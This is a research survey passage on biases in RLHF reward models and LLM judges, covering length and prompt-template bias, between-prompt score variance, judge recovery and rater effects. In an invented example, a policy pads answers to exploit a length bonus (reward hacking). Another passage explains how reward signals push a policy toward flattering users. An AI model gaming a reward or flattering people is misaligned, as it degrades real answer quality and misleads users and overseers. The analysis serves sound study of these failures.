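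Removing a length preference can raise or lower measured accuracy, depending on the test set. In *A Long Way to Go*, most attempts to reduce the correlation with length also reduced accuracy on held-out data. Such data often contain the same length imbalance as the training data, so a length preference wins comparisons there. By contrast, *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) removed the estimated effect of length from the scores of 33 reward models, and accuracy on RewardBench rose for most of them, which means length had been losing them more comparisons than it won. Accuracy fell for a few, by about one point at most.

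Some measurements suggest that length plays a moderate role. *PIKA* (2025) examined 5,000 prompts with five responses each and found that the longest response had the highest score for 30.8% of prompts, compared with the 20% expected if length made no difference. It also reports a correlation of 0.31 between length and score across all prompts, but part of this may come from prompts that lead to both long answers and high scores, so the 30.8% is better evidence about choices within a prompt. In *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), adding hand-built text features to reward models raised pairwise accuracy by about 7% to 11%, and length and signs of refusal had smaller effects than the other features.

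Length is also an imperfect measure of bias, because a longer answer may contain more useful information. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, point out that annotators are often told to choose the more informative response. They note that format and sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user) also correlate with preference labels. Several earlier corrections remove only the linear correlation between a feature and the score. If raters liked medium-length answers best, that correlation could be zero while length still strongly influenced the score. Li and colleagues instead penalise mutual information, which also captures non-linear relationships.

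Researchers don't have to specify the cues in advance. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) had a language model propose surface patterns as short computer expressions, without showing it the labels. They kept the patterns that predicted the label in two separate parts of the data. In RewardBench 2, these included length and formatting in the Focus domain, refusal wording in Safety and headers in Factuality. A given model may not use a cue that predicts the label, so Ravuru and Srivastava also edit the cue out of a text and check whether the model's prediction changes. On a language inference task, nine of ten cues passed this test for BERT, but only six did for RoBERTa. They did not run the test on reward models, so the RewardBench 2 results don't show which of these cues reward models use.

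A reward model could also use authorship as a cue. Some RewardBench pairs compare a response from Llama 2 Chat 70B with one from Guanaco 13B, and a reward model that recognised the stronger model's style could win these comparisons without checking the content. Authorship cannot separate two on-policy responses, because the same model wrote both. But they may still differ in the features that reveal authorship, such as tone and layout, and training can move the policy towards the features that score well.

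*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) offers evidence against heavy reliance on style. Its correct answers depend on an individual user's criteria, and classifiers that used only stylistic features never exceeded 65% accuracy, so style could still contribute up to 15 points above guessing. In a more direct test, one language model changed the wording and sentence structure of every response but kept the meaning, and the reward models' preferences mostly stayed the same. Using one model for every rewrite also removes many clues to the original author, though differences in length and organisation may remain.

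### Prompt-template bias

Length can affect a score because it correlates with preferences in the training data. A format can get a high score even without such a correlation. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Prompt-template Bias in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, attribute this to the prompt offset, which Bradley-Terry training does not constrain. They began the study after noticing that RLHF made models in commercial products favour particular formats.

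Suppose the training data contain requests for technology articles and requests for advertisements, and both responses to each request have the requested format. The reward model may give the article group much higher rewards overall. Because it processes the prompt and response as one continuous text, it may link those higher rewards to the article format, which every response in the group shares, as well as to the prompt. Wang and colleagues call this prompt-template bias, where the template is whatever the responses to one kind of prompt have in common.

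During training, both responses in a pair receive the same bonus for their format, so the bonus cancels. It also cancels in held-out pairs of the same kind, so pairwise accuracy does not reveal it. The policy, however, can write an article in reply to a request for an advertisement. Suppose the article format carries a bonus of 4 points, the advertisement format carries none, and the reward model deducts 1 point for using the wrong format. The article then beats an equally good advertisement by 3 points. In the earlier decomposition, the format bonus that looked like a prompt offset a(x) in the training data is now part of the response term q(x, y).

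Wang and colleagues built a dataset of 50,000 prompt-response pairs in 20 formats and trained a reward model from Llama 2 7B. It gave technology articles much higher scores on average than other formats. In one test, the prompt was a request for an original, easily understood advertising phrase about healthy eating, and GPT-4 wrote five responses on the theme. The table shows the scores from the ordinary reward model and from two corrected ones. Prompt bias calibration (PBC) corrects for the template bias, and LPBC also corrects for length.

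| Response | Ordinary | PBC | LPBC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology article | −3.01 | −5.76 | 2.51 |
| Advertisement | −3.15 | −4.19 | 4.48 |
| Personal reflection | −7.50 | −6.83 | 0.50 |
| Diary entry | −7.88 | −6.52 | −0.61 |
| Poem | −8.50 | −5.92 | 2.28 |

The ordinary reward model scores the article 0.14 points above the advertisement, which gives the article only a 53% chance of being preferred under the Bradley-Terry formula. PBC scores the advertisement higher by 1.57 points, and LPBC scores it higher by 1.97. The example illustrates the mechanism, but a single prompt cannot show how common such reversals are.

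PBC adds a second output, the bias head, which predicts the score level C from the model's internal state at the last token of the prompt. The reward model's training loss gains the term

η · [ (r(x, y⁺) − C)² + (r(x, y⁻) − C)² ],

where η sets the strength of the correction. This trains C to match the average score of the responses to the prompt. During reinforcement learning, the reward is r − C.

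Subtracting C cannot by itself correct a preference for the wrong format. Llama 2 processes text from left to right, so its state at the last prompt token contains no information about the response. C is therefore the same for every response to a prompt, so subtracting it doesn't change their order. The new ranking in the advertisement example must come from the extra loss term, which changes the scores r during training. If C equals the average of the two scores, the term in brackets is half the squared gap between them. The penalty therefore also shrinks gaps that reflect real differences in quality, which may explain why Wang and colleagues observed lower reward model accuracy as the correction grew stronger.

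For a broader test, they trained reward models on a public dataset of about 76,000 preference pairs, then used each model to train a policy. ODIN is an earlier method that corrects only for length. The first two columns of results show the reward models' accuracy, and the other columns show the policies' scores on tests of knowledge (MMLU), reading comprehension (DROP) and conversation (MT-Bench).

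| Method | RewardBench Chat | RewardBench Chat Hard | MMLU | DROP | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.7 | 41.9 | 43.8 | 29.5 | 3.09 |
| ODIN | 85.2 | 37.9 | 42.3 | 29.8 | 3.12 |
| PBC | 74.0 | 34.4 | 43.8 | 31.6 | 2.98 |
| ODIN + PBC | 89.1 | 40.4 | 45.6 | 32.0 | 3.21 |
| LPBC | 88.2 | 45.4 | 45.9 | 31.6 | 3.67 |

PBC alone lowered Chat accuracy by almost 16 points and slightly reduced the policy's conversation score. Combining it with a length correction worked better, and LPBC produced the best results on MMLU and MT-Bench. None of these benchmarks measures how often a policy answers in the wrong format, so the evidence that prompt-template bias exists is stronger than the evidence that PBC removes its effect on policies.

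### How the policy exploits a cue

When a reward model's accuracy comes from length or format, the policy can raise its score by changing those features, whereas it can't change a prompt offset. Whether this improves the answers depends on whether the features still correlate with quality after the policy has changed. A rise in score without a matching rise in quality is called reward hacking.

In an invented example, a reward model's score equals true quality plus half a point per 100 words. The starting policy usually gives a short or detailed answer, but 2% of the time it pads a short answer with repetition. The last two columns show the optimal policy under a strong and a weak KL penalty.

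| Response | Words | Quality | Score | Starting policy | β = 1 | β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 100 | 1 | 1.5 | 49% | 10% | 0% |
| Detailed | 300 | 2 | 3.5 | 49% | 76% | 6% |
| Padded | 800 | 1 | 5.0 | 2% | 14% | 94% |
| Average quality | | | | 1.49 | 1.76 | 1.06 |

This reward model would be 100% accurate on a test set that contains only short and detailed answers. With the strong penalty, the length bonus helps because it widens the gap between the detailed answer and the short one. But with the weak penalty, the policy almost always pads, and average quality falls below its starting level, a decline that a prompt offset could not have caused.

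## How much of a reward model's scores and agreement with labels is due to the prompt?

In recent measurements, about half of the variance in reward models' scores lies between prompts. The share of their agreement with reference labels that comes from the prompt varies more. In the most detailed study, differences among responses to the same prompt account for only about an eighth of the overall correlation.

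### Estimating the between-prompt share

The between-prompt share is the fraction of total score variance that lies between prompts. Dividing the variance of the prompts' average scores by the total variance overestimates this share when there are few responses per prompt, because the averages also vary by chance. For example, if the scores were random numbers and each prompt had two responses, the averages would have half the variance of single scores, so the estimate would be 50% even though the true share is zero.

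The intraclass correlation corrects for this. Let V be the variance of the prompt averages, W the average sample variance among responses to one prompt, and k the number of responses per prompt. Then

share = (V − W/k) / (V − W/k + W).

If each prompt has two responses, V = 1.5 and W = 1, then the corrected between-prompt variance is 1 and the share is 50%, while the simple method gives 75%. The share is also the expected correlation between the scores of two responses to the same prompt. Estimates of the share can fall slightly below zero when the true share is close to zero.

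A high between-prompt share of score variance does not make a reward model good or bad. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski show that adding a different constant to the scores for each prompt can produce any share from 0% up to but not including 100%. Suppose the between-prompt and within-prompt variances are both 1, so the share is 50%. Tripling the distance of each prompt's mean score from the overall mean raises the between-prompt variance to 9 and the share to 90%. Subtracting each prompt's mean score lowers the share to 0%. Pairwise accuracy is the same in all three cases.

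The share due to the prompt also depends on whether it is calculated from raw scores or from their ranks. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct as a judge, the share was 0.32 for raw scores and 0.46 for ranks.

### Shares in published reward models

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski measured the share on two sets of human-rated responses. *HelpSteer* (2023) introduced the older set, in which one 43-billion-parameter model wrote four responses to each prompt and annotators rated each response independently of the others. The newer set, from *HelpSteer2* (2024), has two responses per prompt. Both use a helpfulness scale from 0 to 4. The table shows six reward models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The first three were trained on preference pairs and the others on ratings. The "generic" columns give the share when one fixed instruction replaces every prompt.

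| Source of scores | HelpSteer2 | HelpSteer2, generic | HelpSteer | HelpSteer, generic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| Tulu-3-8B-RM | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.79 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 0.34 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| DPA-Mistral-7B | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.79 |
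| Human ratings | −0.01 | | 0.26 | |

On HelpSteer, the researchers tested eighteen scorers, including language models acting as judges, and found shares from 0.45 to 0.65, all above the human share of 0.26.

Part of that difference comes from noise in the human ratings. A single annotator's inconsistency adds to the variance within prompts, which lowers the human share, whereas a reward model normally gives the same text the same score every time. Dividing the human share by the reliability of the ratings corrects for this. No one measured that reliability on HelpSteer, so Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used four estimates from HelpSteer2, which gave corrected shares between 0.32 and 0.55. At the upper end, human ratings cluster by prompt about as much as many of the models' scores do.

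Noise cannot explain the gap on HelpSteer2, because a share of zero stays at zero after the correction. The estimate is also precise, since the human share on the 10,160 prompts in the training set was 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.01 to 0.04.

However, this does not mean that people in general rate all prompts' answers at the same level, because HelpSteer2's annotators rated a prompt's responses in sequence, which may have led them to spread the ratings apart. Their verbosity ratings had a share of 0.00, compared with 0.46 on HelpSteer, so something in the choice of responses or the rating procedure affected more than the helpfulness ratings. Complexity ratings had a share above 0.6 in both datasets, which is natural because some questions call for more complex answers than others. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski say they cannot separate the effects of response source, annotators and procedure.

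Response length explains little of the reward models' clustering. Removing its effect changed the six HelpSteer2 shares by at most 0.05. Multi-turn conversations contributed more. On single-turn prompts alone, the shares ranged from 0.28 to 0.45.

The training loss also affects the shares. When Qwen3 1.7B was trained on the same data with two losses, Bradley-Terry produced average shares of 0.54 on HelpSteer2 and 0.71 on HelpSteer, while regression on ratings produced 0.33 and 0.45. This is consistent with the Bradley-Terry loss leaving the prompt offset free. But even the regression models clustered their scores more than the annotators did.

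### Replacing the prompt with a generic instruction

Scores can cluster by prompt because the prompt itself affects the score, or because responses to the same prompt resemble each other. To separate these causes, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski replaced every prompt with a fixed instruction such as "Please respond" and rescored the responses. The reward model then had no information about the original prompt except what the response revealed. Scores from all six models still clustered substantially by original prompt, as the table shows.

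The prompts with high averages in one condition were often not those with high averages in the other, so the original clustering did not necessarily come from the responses too. On HelpSteer, URM's share fell slightly, from 0.58 to 0.54, but the correlation between the two sets of prompt averages was only 0.01. For Tulu 3 the correlation was 0.54, so a larger part of its prompt levels can be recovered from the responses alone.

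Replacing the original prompts with a generic instruction also removed most of the correlation between the reward models' prompt averages and human averages. On HelpSteer, the correlations were 0.40 to 0.58 with the original prompts and −0.03 to 0.15 with the generic instruction. However, a generic instruction before a detailed answer may be unlike anything in a reward model's training data. The six models clearly use the prompt, since pairing a response with a random wrong prompt lowered its score by 1.1 to 3.7 standard deviations on HelpSteer2.

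The policy has some control over clustering that comes from the responses. Suppose all four sampled answers to a medical question contain long disclaimers, and the reward model gives lower scores to answers with disclaimers. The penalty appears in the data as between-prompt variance, but a policy that learned to leave out the disclaimers would avoid it. The measured between-prompt share therefore depends on which responses were sampled, and it can overstate how much of the score is a true prompt offset.

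### Predicting the average score from the prompt

Even when a high share of the variance in scores is between prompts, a prompt's text may not predict its score level. Hasanaliyev and colleagues tested this for one reward model, OpenAssistant-RM. They averaged its scores over 32 responses per prompt, and a linear model given only the prompt explained 46% to 59% of the variance in these averages.

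The other two reward models in the study were less predictable. The linear model explained 29% to 45% of the variance for GRM-2B-RM and 22% to 44% for InternLM-RM. These totals include differences between the study's four prompt categories: coding, mathematics, instruction following and general chat. Within mathematics, the linear model explained almost nothing for GRM-2B-RM with three of the five language models. For Llama 3.1 8B, it did worse than predicting the category's average.

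Hasanaliyev and colleagues suggested that the result could come from a single scale for all prompts, or from responses, such as refusals, that always score low. They did not directly test either explanation, and they did not find enough refusals to obviously account for the result on their own.

These percentages are shares of the variance in prompt averages, which is only part of the variance in individual scores. If half of all score variance lies between prompts, and the prompt's text predicts half of that, the text predicts about a quarter of the variance in individual scores.

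Modrzejewski and Radzikowski ran a similar test on HelpSteer2 and could explain only 7% to 31% of the variance in prompt averages. Each average covered two responses instead of 32, so it contained more noise that no prompt-based model could predict. The figure rose to between 38% and 53% when they tested the linear model on the prompts they had used to fit it, so predictability needs testing on new prompts. Hasanaliyev and colleagues tested on new prompts, and also used the predictions to choose which language model should answer each prompt.

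### From scores to agreement with labels

A prompt-level part in the scores raises pointwise agreement only if the labels have a matching part. Landesberg measured the prompt-level part of both scores and labels on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Each prompt had four responses: two from the same configuration of Llama 3.3 70B, one from that model with a different system prompt, and one from a Llama model with 405 billion parameters. GPT-5, the judge, scored each response from 0 to 100 without seeing the others. Each response also had a stored reference label between 0 and 1.

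With responses to all prompts pooled, the judge's scores correlated with the labels at 0.471. Landesberg then subtracted each prompt's average from both the scores and the labels, and the correlation fell to 0.267. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in the scores and 81% of the variance in the labels.

These figures are enough to calculate how much the within-prompt differences contribute to the pooled correlation, a number that Landesberg does not report. The pooled correlation is a sum of two terms, each weighted by the variance available to it:

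r = r_between × √(0.74 × 0.81) + r_within × √(0.26 × 0.19).

The within-prompt term is 0.267 × 0.222 = 0.059. The between-prompt term is therefore the remaining 0.412, which implies a correlation of 0.53 between the prompt averages.

| | Between prompts | Within prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance in judge scores | 74% | 26% |
| Share of variance in labels | 81% | 19% |
| Correlation | 0.53 (calculated) | 0.27 |
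| Contribution to the pooled 0.47 (calculated) | 0.41 | 0.06 |
| Percentage of the pooled correlation (calculated) | 87% | 13% |

Landesberg's 95% interval for the within-prompt correlation is 0.234 to 0.297. If the variance shares are held fixed, the within-prompt contribution is between 11% and 14%.

Agreement is 0.27 once prompt differences are removed, but this within-prompt agreement adds only 0.06 to the pooled figure of 0.47. The fall from 0.47 to 0.27 therefore doesn't mean that more than half of the agreement is usable. The contribution is small partly because the judge is weak at ranking responses to the same prompt, and partly because little of the variance lies within prompts.

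The 13% applies to these four candidates. With so few responses, each prompt's average also reflects which responses happened to be in the set. If the four are random draws from a larger population of responses, a quarter of the response-level agreement ends up in the averages. Multiplying the within-prompt term by 4/3 corrects for this and gives 0.079, or 17% of the pooled correlation. The same correction lowers the between-prompt shares from 74% and 81% to about 65% and 75%, assuming the published shares were computed directly from the averages of the four candidates.

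Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that reward models' prompt averages on HelpSteer2 correlated with human averages at 0.36 to 0.55. Both averages covered the same two responses, so this correlation doesn't by itself show agreement about which prompts had better answers. When the researchers compared a reward model's score for one response with the human rating of the other response to the same prompt, the correlation was within 0.08 of zero.

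### A perfect selector with a lower correlation

Two hypothetical judges show how little the pooled correlation reveals about selection. The first gives every response its prompt's average label, so it cannot tell the four candidates apart. On Landesberg's labels, its pooled correlation would still be √0.81 = 0.90. The second scores each response by exactly how far its label is above or below the prompt's average. It would pick the best response every time, yet its pooled correlation would be only √0.19 = 0.44, lower than GPT-5's 0.47.

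Landesberg proves more generally that, for any pooled correlation strictly between 0 and 1, the gain from selection can be anywhere from zero to the maximum possible.

Machine translation researchers have a similar problem when they check automatic quality metrics against human judgements. *Ties Matter* (2023) distinguishes between the correlation across all translations and the average correlation among translations of the same source text. *Can Automatic Metrics Assess High-Quality Translations?* (2024) found that grouping by source generally lowered the correlation, although it rose for BLEU, an older metric based on word overlap. The paper suggests that the drop occurs because most metrics are trained to predict the quality of one translation at a time.

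Translation researchers also have a real version of the judge that cannot tell responses apart. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025) describes a "sentinel" metric that sees only the source text, so it gives every translation of that text the same score. A good test of metrics should rank it near the bottom. In RLHF, a reward model that saw only the prompt would provide the same check on tests of reward models.

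### Recovery

Recovery is the average gain in quality over a random choice from picking the highest-scored response, divided by the gain from picking the best response. Landesberg gives an example with four responses of quality 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A random choice averages about 0.74. A judge that gives all four the same score does no better, so its recovery is zero. If a judge tied the top two and scored the others lower, the average would be 0.80 and recovery would be 37%.

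In the main benchmark, GPT-5's recovery was 21.0%. It picked the highest-labeled response for 31.6% of prompts, compared with about 25% for a random choice.

Recovery equals the within-prompt correlation, ρ, if scores and quality both follow a standard normal distribution within each prompt and there are no ties. A response with score s then has an average quality of ρs. The highest of four scores averages about 1.03, so choosing that response yields an average quality of 1.03ρ. A perfect choice yields 1.03, so recovery is ρ. For GPT-5, this formula predicts a recovery of 27%, fairly close to the observed 21.0%. Using the pooled correlation instead would have predicted 47%.

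Landesberg also estimates that a judge would need a correlation of 0.17 to reach 25% recovery and 0.42 to reach 50%. These thresholds are rough at best, since GPT-5 had a correlation of 0.27 but recovered less than 25%.

### Ties and pairwise judging

As a judge, GPT-5 could give any whole-number score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 values. It gave two responses to the same prompt equal scores in 66.5% of pairs, while their labels were equal in only 16.1%. For 99% of prompts, at least two responses tied for the highest score. GPT-5 could therefore help mainly by ruling out weaker responses, and the choice among the rest was random.

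Having only 20 possible scores need not reduce recovery much. In a calculation that held the judge's underlying noise fixed, Landesberg found a recovery of 57.6% with continuous scores, 54.9% with 20 levels and 40.8% with five. The number of ties suggests that GPT-5 gave most responses to a prompt one of very few scores. In a separate test, rounding the scores to 20 levels did not change recovery, but this is weak evidence because the original scores already had about 20 values.

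GPT-5 judged 7,000 pairs of responses in two ways, by scoring each response separately and by comparing the two side by side. Comparing them side by side recovered much of the information lost in separate scoring.

| Measure | Separate scores | Side by side |
|---|---|---|
| Ties | 59.8% | 3.9% |
| Agreement with labels when not tied | 75.2% | 81.1% |
| Agreement counting each tie as half right | 60.5% | 80.6% |
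| Recovery, best of two | 21.1% | 61.2% |

In 3,662 pairs, the two responses got the same score when scored separately, although the labels favoured one of them. When GPT-5 compared the responses side by side, it chose a winner in 97.9% of these pairs and was right 78.5% of the time, so it could often detect differences that were missing from the separate scores. These figures are somewhat inflated because 500 of the 7,000 pairs included a deliberately bad response.

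Breaking ties without a direct comparison helped less. On 500 prompts, averaging five scores per response reduced ties for first place from 99% to 29% of prompts, but raised accuracy only from 48.4% to 51.4%. Reading responses side by side seems to give the judge better information as well as a finer scale.

The evidence is mixed on whether pairwise comparisons work better than separate scores for choosing among four responses. Combining the available comparisons raised recovery from 20.7% to 51.3% on 3,741 prompts, but almost none of those prompts had all six possible comparisons. When Landesberg ran all six, separate scores did better. GPT-4.1-mini's recovery was 26.2% with separate scores and 12.3% with comparisons on 100 prompts, and GPT-5's was 79.8% with separate scores and 68.6% with comparisons on 40 prompts. GPT-5's 79.8% is nearly four times its recovery in the main benchmark, so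 the two tests may not be comparable.

### How far the 13% applies elsewhere

The calculation is for one judge. Landesberg tested five others on 500 of the prompts and found a lower correlation within prompts for each, but the difference varied widely.

| Judge | Pooled correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
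| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

Recovery follows the within-prompt correlation more closely than the pooled correlation. Claude Sonnet 4 is an exception, with slightly higher recovery than GPT-4.1-mini despite a lower within-prompt correlation. Rescaling the scores to match the labels without changing their order raised the pooled correlation by about 23% on average, but recovery fell by 0.3 percentage points.

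A judge's correlation and recovery depend on the candidate responses as well as on the judge. When Landesberg added the deliberately bad response to each prompt's set, GPT-5's pooled correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and its recovery from 21.0% to 67.2%, although its ability to distinguish the original four responses had not changed. The main benchmark also mixes responses from several policies, whereas RLHF compares responses from one. A pilot sampled four responses per prompt from Llama 3.3 70B and used GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. The correlation was 0.70 pooled and 0.29 within prompts, and recovery was only 2.2%. The pilot used 24 prompts, which is too few to show how typical that recovery is.

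The prompt can inflate agreement less on tasks with objective answers. On 512 mathematics problems with 32 answers each, differences between problems accounted for only 30% of the variance in correctness. The judge's correlation was 0.38 when all answers were pooled and 0.30 within problems.

With human ratings of helpfulness, the drop can disappear. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested six reward models on HelpSteer. The models' scores had pooled rank correlations of 0.39 to 0.54 with the ratings, and 0.42 to 0.56 after the prompt level was removed from both the scores and the ratings. By a rough calculation like the one above, about two fifths of the pooled agreement comes from within-prompt differences, three times the proportion in Landesberg's benchmark. On HelpSteer2, removing the prompt level raised the range of correlations from 0.30–0.50 to 0.41–0.59. The human ratings in HelpSteer2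 have almost no prompt level, so the prompt level in the reward models' scores acts as noise and makes the models look worse at ranking responses than they are.

It is also unclear who or what produced Landesberg's labels. Landesberg takes them as given from an earlier pipeline and acknowledges that they only approximate true quality. A related paper, *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025), used 4,961 Arena prompts and reference labels that cost 16 times as much as the judge's scores. A ratio that small fits a stronger language model better than paid human raters. If a language model also produced the labels in the 5,000-prompt benchmark, part of the 0.47 could reflect biases it shares with GPT-5, such as giving low scores to every answer on certain topics.

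## How much of the measured fit is due to who the rater is?

A reward model can fit ratings better by learning about the raters as well as the responses. Some people rate everything highly, some use more of the scale, and some prefer different responses. Correcting for high ratings or a wide scale makes predicted ratings more accurate but doesn't help the policy choose between responses. Learning how preferences differ helps the policy only if it has some information about the rater.

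### Rater effects in a single comparison

The earlier decomposition gave each rater j an offset b(j). Real raters also differ in scale, s(j), which is how far apart they place good and bad responses. With both included, the rating of response y to prompt x is

rating = μ + b(j) + s(j) · [ a(x) + q(x, y) ] + d(x, y, j) + ε,

where s(j) averages 1 over all raters. If rater j judges two responses to the same prompt, the difference between the ratings, apart from noise, is

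s(j) · [ q(x, y₁) − q(x, y₂) ] + d(x, y₁, j) − d(x, y₂, j).

The rater offset and the prompt offset cancel when the same rater scores two responses to the same prompt. A positive scale widens or narrows the gap between the two scores, but of these terms only the rater-by-response effect d can reverse it.

Suppose four people rate responses A and B to the same prompt.

| Rater | Rating of A | Rating of B | Gap |
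|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 70 | 60 | +10 |
| Strict | 50 | 40 | +10 |
| Wide scale | 75 | 55 | +20 |
| Different preference | 60 | 70 | −10 |

A reward model with no information about the raters might predict 70 for A and 60 for B every time. The next table shows how its fit improves as it accounts for each effect. The last column gives the average rating a policy gets by always choosing the response with the higher average score.

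| What the reward model knows | RMSE | Pairwise accuracy | Average rating the policy earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about raters | 11.5 | 75% | 63.75 |
| Offsets | 5.6 | 75% | 63.75 |
| Offsets and scales | 5.0 | 75% | 63.75 |
| Offsets, scales and preferences | 0 | 100% | 63.75 |

Choosing at random would earn 60, so the policy gains 3.75 points from the reward model having learned that most people prefer A. The rest of what the reward model has learned reduces RMSE to zero and raises accuracy by 25 points, but the policy gains nothing from it. A policy given each rater's preference could choose B for the fourth person and earn 66.25.

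Raj proves that correcting for each rater's offset and scale leaves pairwise accuracy and best-of-n choices unchanged if every rater's scale is positive. A regression on a few noisy ratings may produce a negative scale. This happened for one of Raj's 1,394 raters and did not change the measured accuracy.

### What a policy gains when it cannot tell raters apart

A policy that sees only the prompt must give every rater the same distribution of responses. Let w(j) be the probability that rater j judges the answer, and r(x, y, j) the reward that this rater would give. The policy's average reward for prompt x is

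Σⱼ w(j) Σ_y π(y | x) r(x, y, j) = Σ_y π(y | x) r̄(x, y), where r̄(x, y) = Σⱼ w(j) r(x, y, j).

We can swap the two sums because the policy's probabilities do not depend on the rater. This leaves only the average reward r̄, and the KL penalty does not depend on the rater either. Training on individual raters' rewards therefore has the same optimum as training on their average.

In the extreme case, half the raters give response A a reward of 1 and response B a reward of 0, and the other half do the opposite. A reward model that receives the rater's identity can reach 100% pairwise accuracy. A policy that chooses A with probability p for every rater has an expected reward of 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5, whatever p is. All 50 points of accuracy above chance come from the rater-by-response effect, which this policy cannot use to increase its reward.

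If raters split 70–30 in favour of A, a reward model given the rater's identity still reaches 100% accuracy, while one without it reaches 70% by always choosing A. The policy can earn 0.7 instead of the 0.5 from choosing at random, so it can use 20 of the first model's 50 points of accuracy above chance.

A choice between two responses records which one the rater preferred, but not how strongly. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) show in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that a Bradley-Terry model trained on judgements made in different states of mind fits the average of the choice probabilities, which can favour a different response from the average of the rewards. The same equations apply when the judgements come from different people.

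Suppose 60% of raters prefer A by a reward gap of 2, and 40% prefer B by a gap of 4. The average reward favours B by 0.4. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the first group has an 88% chance of choosing A and the second group a 2% chance, so A wins 53.6% of comparisons. A reward model fitted to those choices scores A higher by 0.14, and the policy moves towards A. Rater scale thus affects the pooled result by changing how consistently each person chooses, although it never reverses which option a person prefers. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, cite earlier work that identifies this kind of averaging with the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks options by how often they beat the alternatives. They warn that it can produce counterintuitive results and poor answers for minority groups.

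A tendency that most raters share stays in the average, so the policy can use it. Collecting more labels would average out shifts in individual raters' choices if they were independent and centred on zero, but it would not remove a persistent shift in one direction. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that stressful working conditions may cause such a shift in many annotators' choices, for instance towards emotionally validating replies. They have a plan for testing this hypothesis but no measurements yet.

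### When the prompt reveals the rater

Prompts often contain clues about who wrote them. Someone who mentions a hospital shift probably wants more technical detail than someone who asks what a blood test is. If the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer, the relevant average for the policy is over the people who would write that prompt, rather than over all raters.

In the evenly split example, suppose a phrase in the prompt correctly indicates the rater's preference 80% of the time. A policy that follows that phrase earns 0.8 on average instead of 0.5. The reward model can reach 80% accuracy from the prompt and response alone, and 100% if it also knows the rater. The policy can use 30 of the 50 percentage points of accuracy above chance, because that part of the rater-by-response effect has become an interaction between prompt and response.

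The same calculation applies to personalization and flattery. A prompt such as "I've finally finished my novel and I think it's the best thing I've written" reveals what the writer hopes to hear. If people who write such prompts rate praise more highly, a policy gets more reward for praising the novel, just as it does for giving a nurse technical detail. The reward doesn't show whether satisfying a preference serves the user or only pleases them.

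This pattern appears in real data. In a review of sycophancy research, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe an analysis of existing human preference data in which people were more likely to prefer responses that matched a user's views. They also describe a theoretical result that whether training makes a policy more flattering depends on the covariance between agreement and reward among the starting policy's own responses. That covariance lies within prompts, so no offset can cancel it.

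### Recognizing annotators from their writing

Researchers studied clues to the annotator's identity before RLHF became common. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) examined three language-understanding datasets written by annotators, with a few people writing most of each one. Geva et al. trained BERT, a standard language model of the time, with and without an annotator identifier in its input.

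| Dataset | Examples | Annotators | Accuracy without identifier | Accuracy with identifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 5,457 | 84 | 52.2% | 56.4% |
| CommonsenseQA | 11,096 | 132 | 53.6% | 55.3% |
| MNLI | 402,517 | 380 | 82.9% | 84.5% |

The annotator identifier helped on all three datasets, although the CommonsenseQA gain was not statistically significant. BERT could also recognize some prolific annotators from the text alone. For the five most productive CommonsenseQA annotators, its F1 scores (a measure that combines precision and recall, with a maximum of 1) were between 0.76 and 0.91. On MNLI, where the work was spread more evenly among annotators, the scores were below 0.5.

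Geva and colleagues tested how much the models depended on familiar annotators by evaluating them on examples from annotators absent from the training data. On OpenBookQA, accuracy for all five groups of unfamiliar annotators was 12 to 23 points lower than on random test sets of the same size. On the other two datasets, it fell for about half the groups, by up to 10 points on CommonsenseQA and 5 on MNLI.

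Those annotators might simply have written harder questions. To check this, the researchers moved 10% to 30% of one annotator's examples into the training set, which should help little if the examples are inherently hard. Accuracy on the remaining examples rose by 10 to 20 points on OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA but barely changed on MNLI. Familiarity with the annotator therefore mattered on the two smaller datasets, while differences in difficulty probably explain most of the MNLI results.

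These annotators wrote questions and answers, whereas an RLHF rater usually writes at most the prompt. The nearest equivalent is a chatbot user who writes a prompt and then rates the reply. A reward model that recognized a generous user's style could predict high ratings for every response to that user's prompts. The rater offset would then look like a prompt offset. Some of the between-prompt agreement in pooled tests may come from recognizing generous and strict users.

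### When raters write their own prompts

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar analyse this as confounding, in which a hidden variable affects both the conditions people encounter and the outcomes researchers observe. In one of their examples, the hidden variable is medical expertise. Experts ask more questions about niche topics, receive answers full of jargon, and prefer detailed answers because of their work. Laypeople rarely ask such questions, so the data contain little evidence about how they would judge the same answers. A reward model may learn that niche questions call for jargon, when the preference for jargon comes from the experts who usually ask them.

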